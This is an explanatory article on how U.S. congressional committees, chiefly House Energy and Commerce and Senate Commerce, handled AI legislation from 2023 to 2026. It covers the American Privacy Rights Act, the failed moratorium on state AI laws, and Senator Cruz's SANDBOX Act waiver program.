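# House Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce and the House AI Task Force on AI legislation

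## Which bodies in Congress handle AI, and how did the two commerce committees work together before 2025?

In the United States Congress, committees write most laws before the full House or Senate votes on them. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Senate Commerce) handle most bills about how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Both committees dealt with AI from 2023 to the end of 2026. In 2024 only, a temporary Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence studied the subject for the whole House. All three bodies considered much the same questions, especially what companies owe the people their systems affect and whether states may keep their own AI laws.

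### How a bill moves

When a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that covers its subject. In the House, the Speaker does this on the parliamentarian's advice and can send one bill to several committees. The Senate usually picks one committee, based on the bill's main subject. The committee's chair then decides whether to take up the bill, and most bills go no further. If the chair proceeds, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. In the House, a subcommittee often holds its own markup first. Even a bill that clears committee may never reach a floor vote, because the majority party's leaders control the schedule. In the Senate, the bill normally also needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate.

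Both chambers must pass identical text. If their versions differ, one chamber can accept the other's, the two can trade amendments, or they can appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. The chairs of the committees that produced the two versions usually do much of the bargaining, so a bill on business conduct that only one commerce committee supports tends to stall in the other chamber unless leaders attach it to a larger bill. Energy and Commerce tried that in 2025 with its moratorium on state AI laws.

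### What each committee covers

The House Energy and Commerce Committee says it dates to 1795 and has the broadest jurisdiction of any authorizing committee in Congress. Two of its six subcommittees handle most of its work on AI companies. The Subcommittee on Communications and Technology covers telephone and internet networks, broadcasting and the radio spectrum, and oversees the Federal Communications Commission. The Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, called the Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce in 2023 and 2024, covers consumer protection, data privacy and product safety. It oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. A bill on AI-generated robocalls would normally go to the communications subcommittee, and a bill on what a chatbot company must tell its customers to the commerce subcommittee. Other subcommittees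 deal with AI less directly. In September 2026, for example, the Environment subcommittee examined draft legislation to protect households from water costs associated with data centers.

Senate Commerce covers communications, consumer protection and a good deal of science policy. It also oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. The committee can therefore put a NIST testing program and a consumer protection rule into one bill and mark up all of it. In the House, the same bill would probably go to two committees, because the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology handles NIST and most research policy.

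Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the task force in February 2024. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, co-chaired it. The task force could recommend laws, and did so in a report that December, but it could not mark up bills or send them to the floor.

### Who leads the committees

| | 2023–24 | 2025–26 | From 3 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
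| House majority | Republican | Republican | Democratic |
| Energy and Commerce chair | Cathy McMorris Rodgers (R) | Brett Guthrie (R) | Not confirmed |
| Energy and Commerce ranking member | Frank Pallone (D) | Frank Pallone (D) | Not confirmed |
| Senate majority | Democratic | Republican | Democratic |
| Senate Commerce chair | Maria Cantwell (D) | Ted Cruz (R) | Not confirmed |
| Senate Commerce ranking member | Ted Cruz (R) | Maria Cantwell (D) | Not confirmed |

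Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. They will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate.

The chairs of the two committees were still undecided in early December. Pallone is the obvious candidate in the House, and Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, called him the panel's "potential next chair" in July. In the Senate, seniority would favor Cantwell, and the law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *Democrats Flip the Senate* that seniority has historically counted for most in the choice of chairs. Another law firm, K&L Gates, expected members to settle many of these posts informally in the ten weeks after the election and formalize them in January (*Congressional Oversight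 Following the Midterm Elections*, 2026). The Senate Democratic Caucus's 3 December list, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026), covers only party offices.

The Senate may also create a select committee on AI to work alongside Senate Commerce. A senator proposed one in November, while Senate Democrats debated how to set rules for the technology quickly, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

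### The American Privacy Rights Act

The two committees came closest to writing a law together in 2024. On 7 April, Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired Senate Commerce, and McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. Both represented Washington State. The Congressional Research Service, in *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), found that the draft incorporated elements of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which Energy and Commerce had approved in the previous Congress. Cantwell had spoken against that earlier bill several times, according to the R Street Institute's *Breaking Down the American Privacy Rights Act Discussion Draft*. She put her name to the new draft, which was built largely on the House's work, after negotiating changes.

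The central issue in the negotiation was preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. Congress can write a federal rule as a floor, which leaves states free to demand more, or as a ceiling, which does not. Many businesses wanted a ceiling so that they would face one privacy law instead of a growing number of different ones. Some lawmakers had long refused to override laws such as the California Consumer Privacy Act because they wanted states to keep the power to set stricter rules than Congress.

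The April draft would have overridden state privacy laws that conflicted with the federal standard. In return, individuals could have sued companies that broke certain provisions, after giving the companies 30 days to fix the problem, according to the think tank CSIS in *Modernizing U.S. Commercial Privacy Standards for a Digital Economy*. But state laws on general consumer protection, civil rights, data breaches and the privacy of employees and students would have survived, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in *Top takeaways from the draft American Privacy Rights Act*. The draft also called for a new privacy bureau inside the FTC, comparable in size to its bureaus for consumer protection and competition.

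This was a privacy bill, but its rules on algorithms would have made it a substantial AI law too. The rules applied to "consequential decisions". *Proposed American Privacy Rights Act seeks to establish a comprehensive national framework*, from the law firm White & Case, lists these as decisions about access to housing, employment, education, healthcare, insurance, credit or public accommodations. People could have opted out of having an algorithm make such a decision about them. A job applicant, for example, could have declined to let a company's screening software decide the application. A separate civil rights provision, much like the one in the earlier House bill, dealt with discrimination.

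The House subcommittee approved a version of the draft in May, and on 20 June the committee's leaders posted a third version. It dropped both the civil rights provision and the right to opt out, according to the law firm Akin Gump in *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*. Axios traced the removal of the civil rights language to Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. Many advocacy groups then withdrew their support, according to Brookings in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy*. The revision also did not satisfy the bill's opponents on the right, because it kept the right to sue, the part Republicans objected to most.

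Members introduced the bill as H.R. 8818 on 25 June, two days before the full committee was due to mark it up, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth in *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates*. The day before the markup, Johnson and Scalise spoke with the committee's Republicans without McMorris Rodgers, according to the IAPP in *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*, citing Punchbowl News. The next morning, two minutes before the markup was to begin, a staff member told the audience it was off, Axios reported in *House Energy and Commerce cancels markup* (2024). The cancellation also affected ten other bills on the agenda. "This is not how the House is supposed to operate," McMorris Rodgers told reporters, according to Axios in *What's next for the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024).

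Akin Gump attributes the cancellation to Republican opposition to the right to sue. The IAPP names several causes, most notably friction between McMorris Rodgers and her party's leaders. On either account, the House majority's leadership stopped the bill, and the two committee chairs had not fallen out with each other. The leadership had no part in the bargain and could keep the bill off the floor whatever the committee decided. McMorris Rodgers promised to keep trying, but the committee never marked up the bill, and it expired in January 2025, when she left Congress.

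### Cruz's objections

Cantwell tried to revive the bill in the Senate. On 11 July she held a hearing on privacy and AI, and the Senate Commerce Committee's record, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), contains both leaders' opening statements. She argued that AI made a privacy law more urgent because it lets companies infer sensitive facts from ordinary data at very low cost. She also cited a projection that developers might run out of new high-quality public text as early as 2026, and said that without a strong law, nothing would stop them from turning to private data.

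Cruz agreed that Congress should set a single national privacy standard. Like the bill's supporters, he complained of a "patchwork of state laws". But he said the bill gave too much power to FTC commissioners, and he called its civil rights provisions a cover for policing speech. In the longer prepared text published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he also objected to the bill's limits on data collection, ban on targeted advertising, "uneven" preemption and right to sue. He wanted Congress to start from state laws like Texas's instead.

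Cruz attacked the algorithm rules three weeks after House negotiators had removed them. His criticism fitted the April draft, and probably also the bill Cantwell still hoped to pass, since the removal of the civil rights language worried her. By July the two committee chairs, Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, no longer had an agreed text to defend. Cruz said he had discussed the bill with McMorris Rodgers and would keep offering to work with her. Although both were Republicans, her position on the substance was closer to that of Cantwell, the Democratic chair in the Senate, than to his.

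### The Senate markup of 31 July 2024

Cantwell told reporters after the hearing that she wanted to mark up both the privacy act and a set of AI bills by the end of July. Senate Commerce marked up only the AI bills. It approved nine of them on 31 July, according to *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI*, from the government technology news site FedScoop.

The most prominent bill was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cantwell led with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, it would have given the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, a permanent legal basis and set up testbeds with the national laboratories. The CREATE AI Act would have formally established the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. Other bills dealt with AI education, training for small businesses and a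 public awareness campaign.

In November 2023, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced the bill that went furthest in regulating companies, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. It would have required companies that deploy "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect access to housing or credit, to submit transparency reports to the Secretary of Commerce. For a smaller class of "critical-impact" systems, companies would have had to assess the risks and certify that they met federal testing standards. The bill covered some of the same decisions as the privacy act, but it relied on the Commerce Department for enforcement and gave individuals no new right to sue.

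Cruz criticized the whole package in his opening statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, and accused the committee of taking "the first steps following the Europeans to heavy-handed AI regulation". He argued that large AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then benefit when those rules burden smaller rivals. He called this regulatory capture. OpenAI had endorsed several of the bills and Google had endorsed others, which shows that the companies wanted them but not that they had written them. The charge of heavy-handedness fits most of the package poorly, since research computing and small-business training impose no duties on AI developers, but it fits the Thune–Klobuchar bill better.

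He also offered an amendment to rescind President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, noting that the new Republican platform called for its repeal. The committee voted down the amendment. Not all of his Republican colleagues shared his view of the bills. Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker had sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, and Jerry Moran had written the education and small-business bills with Cantwell.

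His position was consistent with what he had said a year earlier. In a 2023 statement to a subcommittee, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, he said "Let's pause before we regulate" and argued that many existing laws already applied to AI. By July 2024 he was asking for "incremental and targeted" legislation. His example was the Take It Down Act, which he had written with Klobuchar. It targeted people who publish fake explicit images of real people and required platforms to remove such images when victims reported them.

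The markup went more smoothly than the privacy bill had in the House, in large part because most of the bills spent money or organized research. They did not override state laws or expose companies to private lawsuits, the two issues on which the privacy bargain depended. Most also did not need Energy and Commerce. The House versions fell largely under the Science Committee, which approved several in September 2024, including its own version of the CREATE AI Act. Senate Commerce's most productive day on AI in this period therefore involved little cooperation with Energy and Commerce.

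None of the nine bills became law before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the Take It Down Act in the new Congress, and President Trump signed it in May 2025, by which time Cruz was chairing the committee.

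## Why did Energy and Commerce's moratorium on state AI laws fail in the Senate?

In May 2025 Energy and Commerce, under its new chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. It failed mainly because several Senate Republicans would not suspend state protections before Congress had written federal ones. To satisfy Senate budget rules, Cruz, by then chair of Senate Commerce, also turned the ban into a condition on broadband grants, which gave opponents a second objection.

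### The House text

Guthrie announced the provision on 9 May as part of his committee's share of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Republicans planned to pass the package through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. They held 53 Senate seats, so a separate moratorium bill would have needed Democratic votes to reach 60.

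The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, though states could still have passed such laws. Automated decision systems included any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision.

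The committee exempted laws that help companies deploy AI, for instance by speeding up permits, and general laws that treat AI like other technology doing a comparable job. Obernolte said states could therefore keep applying their ordinary laws against fraud and deception, according to the IAPP. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, doubted that the text supported this. The draft listed four exceptions with "and" before the last, so a court might have required a law to meet all four. Before the floor vote, Republicans added an exception for provisions that carry criminal penalties.

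At the 26-hour markup, Guthrie argued that the country needed one national standard, written by both parties, though he admitted that Congress had not yet written one. He and other Republicans said Congress would try to lift the pause before the ten years were up, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement of state AI*. But the moratorium set no deadline for a federal law and would have lasted the full ten years if Congress did nothing.

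Pallone offered an amendment to remove the provision, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech". He said Republicans had refused to advance the bipartisan privacy bill in 2024 and now wanted to leave states powerless as well. House Republican leaders had stopped that bill less than a year earlier, which gave his argument some weight. The committee rejected his amendment 24–29, on party lines.

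Guthrie told reporters that the moratorium language came from Obernolte and members of the task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*. The task force's report, however, had not proposed a moratorium. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, said that Congress had enacted none of the task force's proposals and that a moratorium would ensure further inaction.

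Cruz was already pursuing a similar idea. At a Senate Commerce hearing on 8 May, the day before Guthrie's announcement, he asked technology executives whether they would support a "10-year learning period" for state AI regulation. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, notes that the phrase resembled a 2024 proposal by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. Thierer modelled his proposal on a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access for a fixed period, and Cruz said he planned an AI bill along the same lines, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Considers 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Enforcement*. When reporters asked about coordination with House Republicans, he said only that discussions were under way. The two chambers were in contact by mid-May, but it is unclear whether either chair took the idea from the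 other.

The House passed the whole package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

### The Byrd rule

The House could include almost anything in the package, but the Senate's Byrd rule requires each provision of a reconciliation bill to change federal spending or revenue, and that change must be more than "merely incidental" to the provision's other effects. A provision with no budget effect of its own can survive if it is a necessary term or condition of a provision that has one. The Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian hears both parties and advises on which provisions comply. If a senator objects to a provision and the presiding officer agrees that it breaks the rule, supporters need 60 votes to keep it.

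Energy and Commerce had attached the moratorium to $500 million for modernizing the Commerce Department's computer systems, partly with commercial AI. The implied argument was that conflicting state laws would slow the spread of AI products and so make it harder for the department to buy them. Obernolte argued something close to this at the markup. Weil found the argument hard to believe, because the department could upgrade its computers whether or not Colorado enforced its AI law.

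Precedent also counted against the House text. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised against including a higher minimum wage in a reconciliation bill because she considered its large effects on federal spending incidental to a change in labor policy. She gave similar advice on legal status for some undocumented immigrants. The moratorium was also a major policy change, and its link to the budget was much weaker.

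### Cruz's rewrite

On 5 June Cruz released a Senate version that kept the ten-year period but required states to pause enforcement of their AI laws only as a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). Congress created the $42.45 billion program in 2021 to give 56 states and territories grants to extend internet service. Cruz proposed adding $500 million, which states could also spend on AI infrastructure. Inside Global Tech (2025) wrote that the change was meant to avoid a probable Byrd rule violation in the House text. Congress often attaches conditions to grants, and a condition on spending is easier to defend as a budget matter than an outright ban.

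Cruz's committee said the rewritten moratorium bound only states that chose to take part of the new $500 million, but Cantwell argued in a memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, that the condition reached the entire $42.45 billion. The Commerce Department had already committed that money to the states, but the states had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks. In her reading, they could not do so until they certified their compliance with the moratorium.

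Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million grant and a law requiring certain businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. If Cantwell was right, Utah would have had to stop enforcing that law to spend its grant, even if it declined the new money, whereas Cruz's interpretation would have let it decline the new money and keep both the grant and the law. Two lawyers outside Congress, Arnold and Bullock (2025), wrote in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a court would probably agree with Cantwell.

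The parliamentarian first cleared the provision, which now called the moratorium a "temporary pause", on the weekend of 21 June. People familiar with the process told Axios (2025) that a $25 million set-aside for negotiating bulk discounts on AI infrastructure had helped, because it gave the section a small budget effect of its own. Days later she reopened her review because of the dispute over BEAD. She then ruled that the provision complied only if its conditions applied just to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the issue settled.

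The ruling allowed the provision to stay in the bill but weakened it. Divided equally, the $500 million would have given each state or territory about $9 million. A state such as California could have declined the money and kept enforcing its laws. The version that satisfied the Byrd rule might therefore have left in place much of the "patchwork" that Cruz and Guthrie wanted to remove.

Cruz brought the text to the floor without a committee markup, which the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) had requested on 11 June. Energy and Commerce had debated the moratorium at length in public, but members of the Senate committee had no formal chance to amend it before it reached the floor.

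### The compromise with Blackburn

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on Senate Commerce, had objected to the moratorium since May. She wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against copying an artist's voice without consent, and she said Congress should pass its own protections before suspending the states' protections. On 18 June she and Cantwell held an online discussion with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington State about the harm the moratorium might do.

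Other Republicans resisted. Josh Hawley of Missouri planned an amendment with Democrats to remove the provision. According to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. Supporters included the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, which praised Cruz and Guthrie together.

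On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a shorter moratorium with more exceptions.

| | House text | Cruz's rewrite | Blackburn–Cruz compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Ten years | Five years |
| Legal mechanism | Direct ban on enforcement in every state | Condition on BEAD grants, later limited to the new $500 million | Condition on the new $500 million |
| Exceptions | Laws that ease AI deployment; general laws that treat AI like comparable technology; criminal penalties (added before the House vote) | Laws that ease AI deployment; general, technology-neutral laws | Laws that ease AI deployment; general laws, including those on child safety, publicity rights and deceptive practices, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

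Cruz replaced the House's legal mechanism, but the compromise kept much of the House's wording. *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, the text from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, defines AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems in the same words as Guthrie's committee print. It also uses the phrase "entered into interstate commerce", which House Republicans had added before their floor vote.

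The new exceptions listed the kinds of law Blackburn cared about, but appeared to protect those laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, because AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the new list more favorably, as extra examples of general laws that the moratorium would not touch. Even if that reading was right, companies would have had a strong reason to test the wording in court.

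Cantwell argued against the deal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. She said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still pressure states into the moratorium by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they accepted the new money. The text applied the condition only to states that received some of the $500 million. But if such a state broke the condition, the department could take back "grant funds", and the text did not clearly limit this to the new money. A state that accepted a few million dollars might have put its much larger original grant at risk.

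Cantwell also warned that the burden test would help social media companies fight lawsuits over harm to children. Dozens of state attorneys general were suing Meta over features they said were designed to addict teenagers. She expected companies to argue that such cases placed an undue burden on their recommendation algorithms, which plausibly fell within the definition of automated decision systems. It is unclear whether judges would have accepted that defense, since the compromise named child safety laws among its exceptions.

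Cantwell's warning about robocalls was weaker. Arkansas has restricted automatic dialing for telemarketing since 1981, and she said the moratorium would block such laws because they treat machines differently from human callers. That assumes a court would count a simple dialing machine as AI or as an automated decision system.

The deal lasted about a day. On Monday 30 June, Blackburn said the language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. According to Axios (2025), she wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law before it blocked state AI laws. That evening she joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz blamed outside interests for the collapse of the compromise, which he said Trump had called "a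 terrific agreement".

### The 99–1 vote

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz voted with the majority. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) describes the deleted text as a five-year pause, but Brown and O'Brien say it was ten years, as does Cantwell's office. Ten years fits better with Cruz's withdrawal of the compromise.

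The Senate was far less united against preemption than the margin suggests. If every Democrat supported the amendment, it needed only four Republicans to pass. Blackburn, Hawley and Susan Collins of Maine had already publicly opposed the provision, so the outcome probably depended on very few votes. Once Blackburn left the deal, Republicans who still liked the moratorium had little to gain from a losing vote against their own governors. Cruz himself urged the Senate to remove it. He suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to Axios (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote, but he opposed the wider budget bill, so his vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium.

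The amendment's two sponsors did not oppose preemption in principle either. Cantwell called the House text "probably too broad" in May, but she also said that Congress should set national standards. Her own 2024 privacy bill would have overridden many state laws, and after the vote she said that senators could now work together on a federal framework. Blackburn published a draft AI bill in March 2026 that would preempt conflicting state laws. Both wanted federal protections in exchange for limits on the states, and the moratorium included none.

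Later on 1 July, Guthrie spoke in favor of the Senate bill's provisions on auctioning radio spectrum, which also fell under his committee's jurisdiction. Two days later, the House accepted the Senate's text, which did not include the moratorium.

### The defense bill, the executive order and the White House framework

Supporters tried again in late 2025 with the defense policy bill, which Congress passes nearly every year, often with unrelated measures attached. Preemption never officially made it into the bill, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*. The two Armed Services committees control the defense bill, so neither Guthrie nor Cruz could add the language on his own authority as chair.

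Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so this one told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and declare the states that had them ineligible for BEAD money. The BEAD provision was close to the condition that the Senate had removed in July, although this does not prove that Cruz was involved in the order. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws.

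Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, found in June that the Justice Department was the only agency that had met its deadline. In April the department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's AI law, and the court blocked enforcement within days. But only Congress could preempt state laws broadly, because, as Jung points out, a lawsuit can deal with only one law at a time and the challenger has to prove that the law is unconstitutional.

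The order had also asked White House advisers for a legislative proposal, which they released on 20 March 2026. Under the four-page framework, states could keep their generally applicable laws, control where companies build data centers, and set rules for their own purchases of AI. They could not regulate how companies develop AI or penalize developers for what other people do with their products. In return, Congress would require AI platforms to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm among children, and would protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centers. The framework would not create a new AI regulator.

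This offered more than the moratorium because it paired preemption with some federal protections, as Blackburn had asked. But it also advised Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" for AI companies, while Blackburn's draft would have given developers a legal duty to prevent harm to users. Republicans still had not agreed on what should replace state law.

The same day, Guthrie committed himself to the framework in a joint statement with Speaker Johnson, Majority Leader Scalise, and the chairs of the Judiciary and Science committees. In the statement, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026), they promised to work with Democrats on a national law but named no bill and set no date. Roll Call saw similarities between the framework's section on children and legislation that Energy and Commerce had recently marked up. The framework also endorsed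 temporary waivers of federal rules for AI companies, which Cruz had proposed in a bill the previous fall.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, an ordinary bill based on the framework would need Democratic votes in the Senate. In June, Obernolte released a draft with narrower preemption, which would last three years and cover only state laws aimed at AI model development. He worked on it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had spoken against the moratorium the year before.

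## What did Cruz propose for AI, and did the House committee take it up?

Ten weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, Cruz published a five-part framework for AI legislation and introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules. The bill has no known House companion, and its legislative history shows no action by Energy and Commerce. A year later, Cruz was negotiating a very different bill, which would put safety duties on the most advanced AI developers.

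### The framework of 10 September 2025

Cruz released the framework at a subcommittee hearing with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The framework was an outline for future bills, with five "pillars". Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* describes what Cruz put under each.

| Pillar | Main proposals |
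|---|---|
| Unleash American innovation and long-term growth | The sandbox; faster permits for AI infrastructure; federal datasets for training models |
| Protect free speech in the age of AI | An end to government censorship; new AI goals for NIST; resistance to foreign censorship of Americans |
| Prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation | Federal standards that would probably preempt state laws; resistance to "excessive" foreign regulation |
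| Stop nefarious uses of AI against Americans | Action against impersonation scams and AI-generated sexual depictions of children |
| Defend human value and dignity | Attention to bioethics; opposition to AI-driven eugenics |

According to Lawfare, deregulation is the framework's clear priority. That description fits the first three pillars better than the fourth, which would add restrictions. The fifth is vaguer, but Cruz and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, have introduced a bill that resembles it. The bill would create a commission without regulatory powers to advise Congress on the ethics of new technology, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*.

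The third pillar had the same aim as the moratorium, and Cruz again did not say what federal standard would replace the state laws. Blackburn said at the hearing that states had stepped in to protect creative work because Congress had failed to.

President Trump's AI Action Plan had recommended regulatory sandboxes in July. Cruz's staff said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* that the plan echoed his earlier call for them. Sandboxes predate both. Britain opened one for financial technology in 2016, Wyoming and Arizona followed in 2019, and Utah created one for all industries in 2021.

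### What the SANDBOX Act would let agencies waive

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product while regulators suspend certain rules for a limited time. The *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would give OSTP a year to set up such a program for AI. The program would cover federal agencies' regulations and guidance, including regulations that Congress expressly ordered agencies to write, but it would not let anyone waive a statute.

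A company could apply if it was subject to federal jurisdiction and had incorporated or based its business in the United States, or planned to do so within 180 days of signing a waiver agreement. The bill sets no limit on a company's size or on the number of participants. The product would only have to use AI "in whole or in part", which describes much ordinary software. OSTP's director could also apply for a waiver without a company's request, and if the waiver was approved, any company could seek to use it.

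### How one application would work

Suppose a lender has built software that approves or refuses small loans, but the software cannot easily meet the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule on how lenders must explain refusals.

The lender would send OSTP an application naming the rule, the reason for the waiver and the period it wanted. It would have to describe how the software would help consumers, create jobs, advance AI, make the lender's own business more efficient or bring some other listed benefit. It would also have to list the foreseeable risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices, then explain how it would reduce them and why the benefits outweighed them. The lender would also disclose any criminal convictions among its senior managers and confirm that it would obey every rule once the waiver ended.

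OSTP would have 14 days to forward the application to the bureau, which would consult businesses and technical experts. The bureau would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If it missed the deadline, OSTP would presume the bureau had no objection. If the lender also wanted to avoid another agency's rule, that agency would decide separately, and the application could succeed in part.

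If the bureau refused because borrowers might never learn why the software turned them down, it would have to explain the possible harm, how likely it was, and why it could not approve part of the request. If the bureau named changes that would satisfy it, the lender would have 60 days to make them and could then get a faster second review.

The lender could also appeal to OSTP's director, who would have 60 days to decide whether the lender had answered the bureau's concerns. If so, the director would approve the waiver over the bureau's objection. If the director had filed the original application, the same official would also decide the appeal.

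After an approval, OSTP would have 45 days to send the lender a written agreement, and the waiver would start once OSTP, the lender and the bureau had signed it. These deadlines add up to about five months if the bureau agreed, or seven if it refused and the lender appealed immediately and won.

During the waiver, the bureau could not fine the lender for breaking the rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the statute behind the rule, would still forbid discrimination and entitle rejected applicants to an explanation. Borrowers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages. The lender would have to tell the public that it was testing the software and that the software might not work as intended.

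If the software harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or led to an unfair or deceptive practice, the lender would have 72 hours to notify OSTP and the bureau. But the bill defines the risk of economic damage as likely "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", so the lender might not have to report that its software had wrongly refused someone a loan. If the lender broke the agreement, OSTP would give it at least 30 days to correct the problem before revoking the waiver.

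The waiver would last two years, and the lender could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the lender had failed to correct a breach. The bureau would have no vote on renewals. The program would end after 12 years.

Congress could then make the change permanent. Each year OSTP's director would send it a list of rules to amend or repeal, and any member could introduce a joint resolution to make those changes. If a committee did not act within ten legislative days, it would lose control of the resolution. The House would vote after two hours of debate. In the Senate, opponents could not delay the start of debate, but the bill sets no limit on the debate itself, so supporters would probably need 60 votes to end it. If both chambers passed the resolution within 60 legislative days and the president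 signed it, the rule would change for every lender, including those that had never joined the program.

This procedure would reduce committee chairs' power, since neither Guthrie nor Cruz could have stopped one of these resolutions by declining to take it up.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters said companies sometimes have to follow rules that agencies wrote before modern AI existed. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Amazon, made this argument in Roll Call's *Cruz ‘sandbox’ plan for AI draws support, detractors*. The US Chamber of Commerce also backed the bill. The chip designer Arm said a clear waiver process would reduce uncertainty, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*. Supporters can also argue that the annual list for Congress would let lawmakers see how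 companies had behaved without a rule before deciding whether to repeal it.

Critics objected to special treatment for one technology. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the bill would give companies "roving permission" to break consumer protection and civil rights rules that everyone else must follow. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the bill would treat Americans as test subjects. Public Citizen also objected to OSTP's power to overrule agency heads, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). Hawley thought the companies did not need the help.

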